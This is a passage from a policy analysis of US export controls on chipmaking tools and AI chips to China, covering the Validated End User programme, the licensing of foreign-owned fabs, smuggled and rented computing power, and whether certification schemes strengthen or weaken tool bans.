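Certification run by US officials would not answer the Dutch objection either. The Netherlands could instead attach conditions to its own export licences and accredit the inspectors. The United States would then have to trust the Dutch government to act when inspectors reported a problem.

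### The Validated End User programme

The Validated End User (VEU) programme is the nearest thing to a real trial of checked access for chipmaking tools. The Commerce Department created it in 2007 for companies in China that it trusted to use US goods for civilian purposes. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how it worked:

- **Vetting:** The applicant listed the goods it wanted and the sites that would receive them. Commerce examined its ownership, its record and its plans, and consulted the intelligence agencies. A committee from several departments had to approve the application unanimously, but could withdraw the status by majority vote.
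- **Conditions:** The holder certified that it would use the goods only at approved sites and for civilian purposes. Commerce could also limit the type of chips it made with them and their technical parameters.
- **Reports:** Commerce reviewed each holder every six months. Once shipments began, it also compared the holder's reports with customs records and data from US exporters.
- **Visits:** The holder agreed to let US officials inspect the site, but Commerce did not have to send any.

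Under an ordinary licence, the US seller is responsible for the conditions and must pass them on to the buyer. The VEU programme made the factory in China directly responsible for them, which is closer to the way an airline holds its own operating certificate.

Visits were the weakest part of the VEU programme. In October 2007 China's commerce ministry barred Chinese organisations from hosting foreign officials on export-control matters without its permission. The Commerce Department had no agreement with Beijing on VEU visits, so it tried to use a 2004 arrangement that covered ordinary licences. It also had not finished its own procedures, and its export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she did not know how the visits would work. GAO recommended suspending the programme until Commerce fixed both problems, but Commerce disagreed.

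Checks under ordinary licences were not obviously better. From fiscal year 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China, 903 of which required a check after delivery. GAO found that such checks remained limited, and Commerce would not let it publish how many had taken place.

### What happened to the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC fabs?

The programme became far more important after the United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022. BIS first gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver for their Chinese fabs, then extended their VEU status in 2023 so shipments could continue, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). TSMC's Nanjing fab had the same status.

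On 29 August 2025 BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it would end these arrangements. It complained that no US-owned fab in China had the same privilege, but did not accuse the companies of diverting any tools. BIS planned to license equipment to keep existing fabs running, but not to expand or upgrade them. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), it estimated that the change would bring 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

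The status ended on 31 December 2025, and annual licences took its place. Reuters' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that both companies had permission to bring in equipment in 2026. TSMC received a similar licence for Nanjing, which it said "ensures uninterrupted fab operations", according to LexisNexis. With annual licences, BIS can ask for evidence every year, but the companies cannot be sure of receiving tools in later years.

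Samsung and SK Hynix have kept investing despite that uncertainty. Wang (2026) reported in August, in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, that both firms were spending more on equipment for their Chinese flash-memory plants through 2027, even as their access to Western tools became less predictable. By October they were upgrading Chinese factories to make more advanced memory for AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading Chinese factories*. Samsung said it was upgrading in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with BIS's stated plan not to license upgrades. Either BIS has become more flexible, or the companies are using equipment that does not need its approval.

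The programme's history does not show whether checks can prevent diversion. Without published inspection results, outsiders cannot tell whether the Korean and Taiwanese fabs kept to their conditions because of the checks or would have done so anyway. Samsung and SK Hynix compete with CXMT and have commercial reasons not to share machines with it. A fab owned by SMIC or Huawei does not have the same reasons, so Samsung's compliance is weak evidence of how a Chinese owner would behave under the same rules.

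The withdrawal does show a weakness in certification. A company accepts inspections because it expects reliable access in return. If it can lose that access at 120 days' notice even if it has broken no rules, it has less reason to spend money on compliance.

According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also kept AMEC, one of China's leading makers of chipmaking tools, on the VEU list until December 2024, which made it easier to sell controlled goods to the company. Certifying civilian use did not address the risk that AMEC could keep its promise to use every import for civilian purposes and still become better at replacing US tools.

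### The data-centre version

*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) extended the BIS programme to data centres. An approved operator can receive AI chips without a separate licence for each order. In return, the operator must accept on-site reviews, secure its buildings and computers, and submit regular reports. BIS may also ask the host government for assurances. The regulation allows the operator to move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites.

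Operators also have to keep inventory logs, from which an inspector can pick chips at random to test. Logs would help less in a fab, where a scanner can be in its listed place and still be making prohibited chips.

BIS went further in its worldwide chip controls of January 2025, which required operators seeking a new form of VEU status to be able to verify that their chips had not left the approved country. Burga notes that BIS named timed replies as one possible method. The Trump administration never applied those controls and formally rescinded them in November 2026. When BIS approved large chip sales to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in November 2025, it reportedly relied on negotiated commitments to keep China from gaining access.

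Inspections of data centres had a better chance of working than inspections of fabs in China, because a government that wants US chips may let inspectors in, whereas Beijing restricted visits from the start.

### Five routes to AI computing power

China can get AI computing power in five main ways, and neither tool controls nor chip certification covers all of them.

| Route | Do tool controls reach it? | Does chip certification reach it? |
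|---|---|---|
| Smuggled foreign chips | No | Yes, through location checks and audits |
| Licensed foreign chips | No | Yes, but it cannot easily establish their use |
| Foreign chips rented abroad | No | Partly, if the operator must also identify its customers |
| Chips made in China on imported tools | Yes, through sales, parts and servicing | No |
| Chips made in China on Chinese tools | Only through imported components | No |

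Smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Some of the newest chips have also reached China. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Israeli security company Lava reportedly found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips in the networks of state-owned China Telecom in October 2026.

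**Licensed chips** could become a larger source. By May 2026 BIS had reportedly approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the volume cap would allow just under 1 million H200s. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so importing all of them would increase China's total by almost half. Few of these chips had reached the mainland by late summer, partly because Beijing limits imports. Chinese officials have reportedly tied some approvals to minimum purchases of domestic chips.

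Rented computing is harder to count, because the chips may never enter China and the customer may use an intermediary. In July 2026 a White House official said that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. A location check would not have flagged those servers, because they were in Thailand, as declared. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent have needed a licence for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

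A customer could still spread its work over many small rentals. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted suggested that if a customer could split a job over ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be about ten times lower, which would affect many more universities and ordinary companies. A certificate for a data centre could cover its customer checks, but those checks depend on the operator's records as much as on the chips.

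**Chips made in China on imported tools** are the main target of the tool controls. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend AI processors in 2025, but the American Enterprise Institute says most of them used silicon that TSMC had made. Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 relies much more on SMIC. A rough calculation gives the number of scanners this requires, assuming as before that each wafer holds 60 large dies and that 20 percent of them work:

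wafers needed = 1,600,000 / (60 × 0.20) ≈ 133,000

scanner passes = 133,000 × 80 ≈ 10.7 million

At 1.5 million passes a year, seven immersion scanners could do the work, or about 14 if each wafer needed twice as many passes. Chinese firms bought close to 90 such scanners in 2024 alone, so a ban on new sales would come too late to stop Huawei from reaching its target. This is a strong argument for including parts and servicing in a ban. It also suggests that scanners do not currently limit Huawei's output. The American Enterprise Institute names memory and packaging as bottlenecks.

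Huawei might need only a small number of scanners to meet its target, which also makes inspection difficult. Even if inspectors verified that 95 percent of several hundred scanners were making only mature chips, the other 5 percent could be enough.

**Chips made in China on Chinese tools** are beyond the reach of both methods unless the tools contain foreign parts. Patel and colleagues think fewer than 100 critical components, from particular suppliers, need strict controls. Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress in areas such as etching. According to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools* (2026), the two companies began testing AMEC's etching machines for their Chinese factories about two years ago. That was well before BIS withdrew their VEU status, though they may already have feared tighter controls.

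Lithography is further behind. SMIC has been testing China's first domestic immersion scanner, which its maker designed for 28-nanometre chips. The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC is using it with multi-patterning for 7-nanometre chips and possibly 5-nanometre ones. By late 2025 a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. A successful test is still far from volume production, which needs machines that run reliably for months and match one another closely.

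### When do certificates and bans support each other?

Chinese companies can switch between these routes, so closing one makes the others more valuable. If tool controls reduced Huawei's output, its customers would have more reason to smuggle or rent Nvidia chips. If location checks then stopped the smuggling, those customers would depend more on Chinese fabs, and the tool controls would matter more. In this respect, tool controls and chip certification complement each other.

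Supporters of certified sales also argue that lawful access reduces demand for smuggled goods. Tang and Tran expect that Chinese companies with more H200s might rent less computing power abroad. But a company that wants the newest chips may not settle for older ones. Moonshot may have had access to about 20,000 H200s through an agreement with Alibaba, according to the Congressional Research Service, yet it reportedly also used much newer GB300s in Thailand.

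A simple sum can show whether a certified sale reduces China's supply of foreign chips:

change in supply = certified chips that reach China − smuggled chips that the scheme prevents

If BIS allowed companies in Southeast Asia to buy 1 million certified chips that it would otherwise have refused, and smugglers diverted 2 percent of them, China would gain 20,000 chips. China's total supply would still fall if the scheme's audits and location checks kept more than 20,000 other chips from reaching it. CNAS's median estimate is that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, so the scheme would have to stop only about one in seven, which it could plausibly do.

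The result is very different if the certified chips go to China itself. The estimated allowance of nearly 1 million H200s would provide more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Even if the licensed sales had replaced all of that smuggling, China would have ended up with more computing power. The laboratory certificate does not change this, because it covers only performance. The allowance is also more than twice the number of comparable processors that Tang and Tran expected Chinese fabs to make in 2026. Licensing chips to China can therefore undo much of what the tool controls achieve.

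It is less clear that certificates cause governments to relax controls. President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, and BIS set out the laboratory test a month later. Samsung and SK Hynix had a waiver before BIS extended their VEU status. In both cases the decision to allow sales came before the checks. The checks may still have made these decisions easier to defend, particularly to people who did not look closely at what the checks covered.

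Whether certification strengthens the controls on chipmaking tools depends on what would happen without it. If the Dutch government would otherwise block the export of a scanner, a certified sale adds to China's capacity, however good the inspections are. If the government would otherwise accept the buyer's promise to make only mature chips, counters, wafer samples and inspections would strengthen the control. Certification would also strengthen the control on sales to foreign-owned fabs that the MATCH Act exempts, because those sales would otherwise go ahead with fewer checks.

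Congress could keep certificates from weakening a ban by specifying in advance which sales no certificate can permit. The December defence bill takes this approach with AI chips. It would block Blackwell-class sales to China and keep its anti-smuggling checks as a separate requirement. A similar rule for tools could keep EUV scanners out of every fab in China and require Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC to pass an inspection before BIS renews their annual licences for other equipment.
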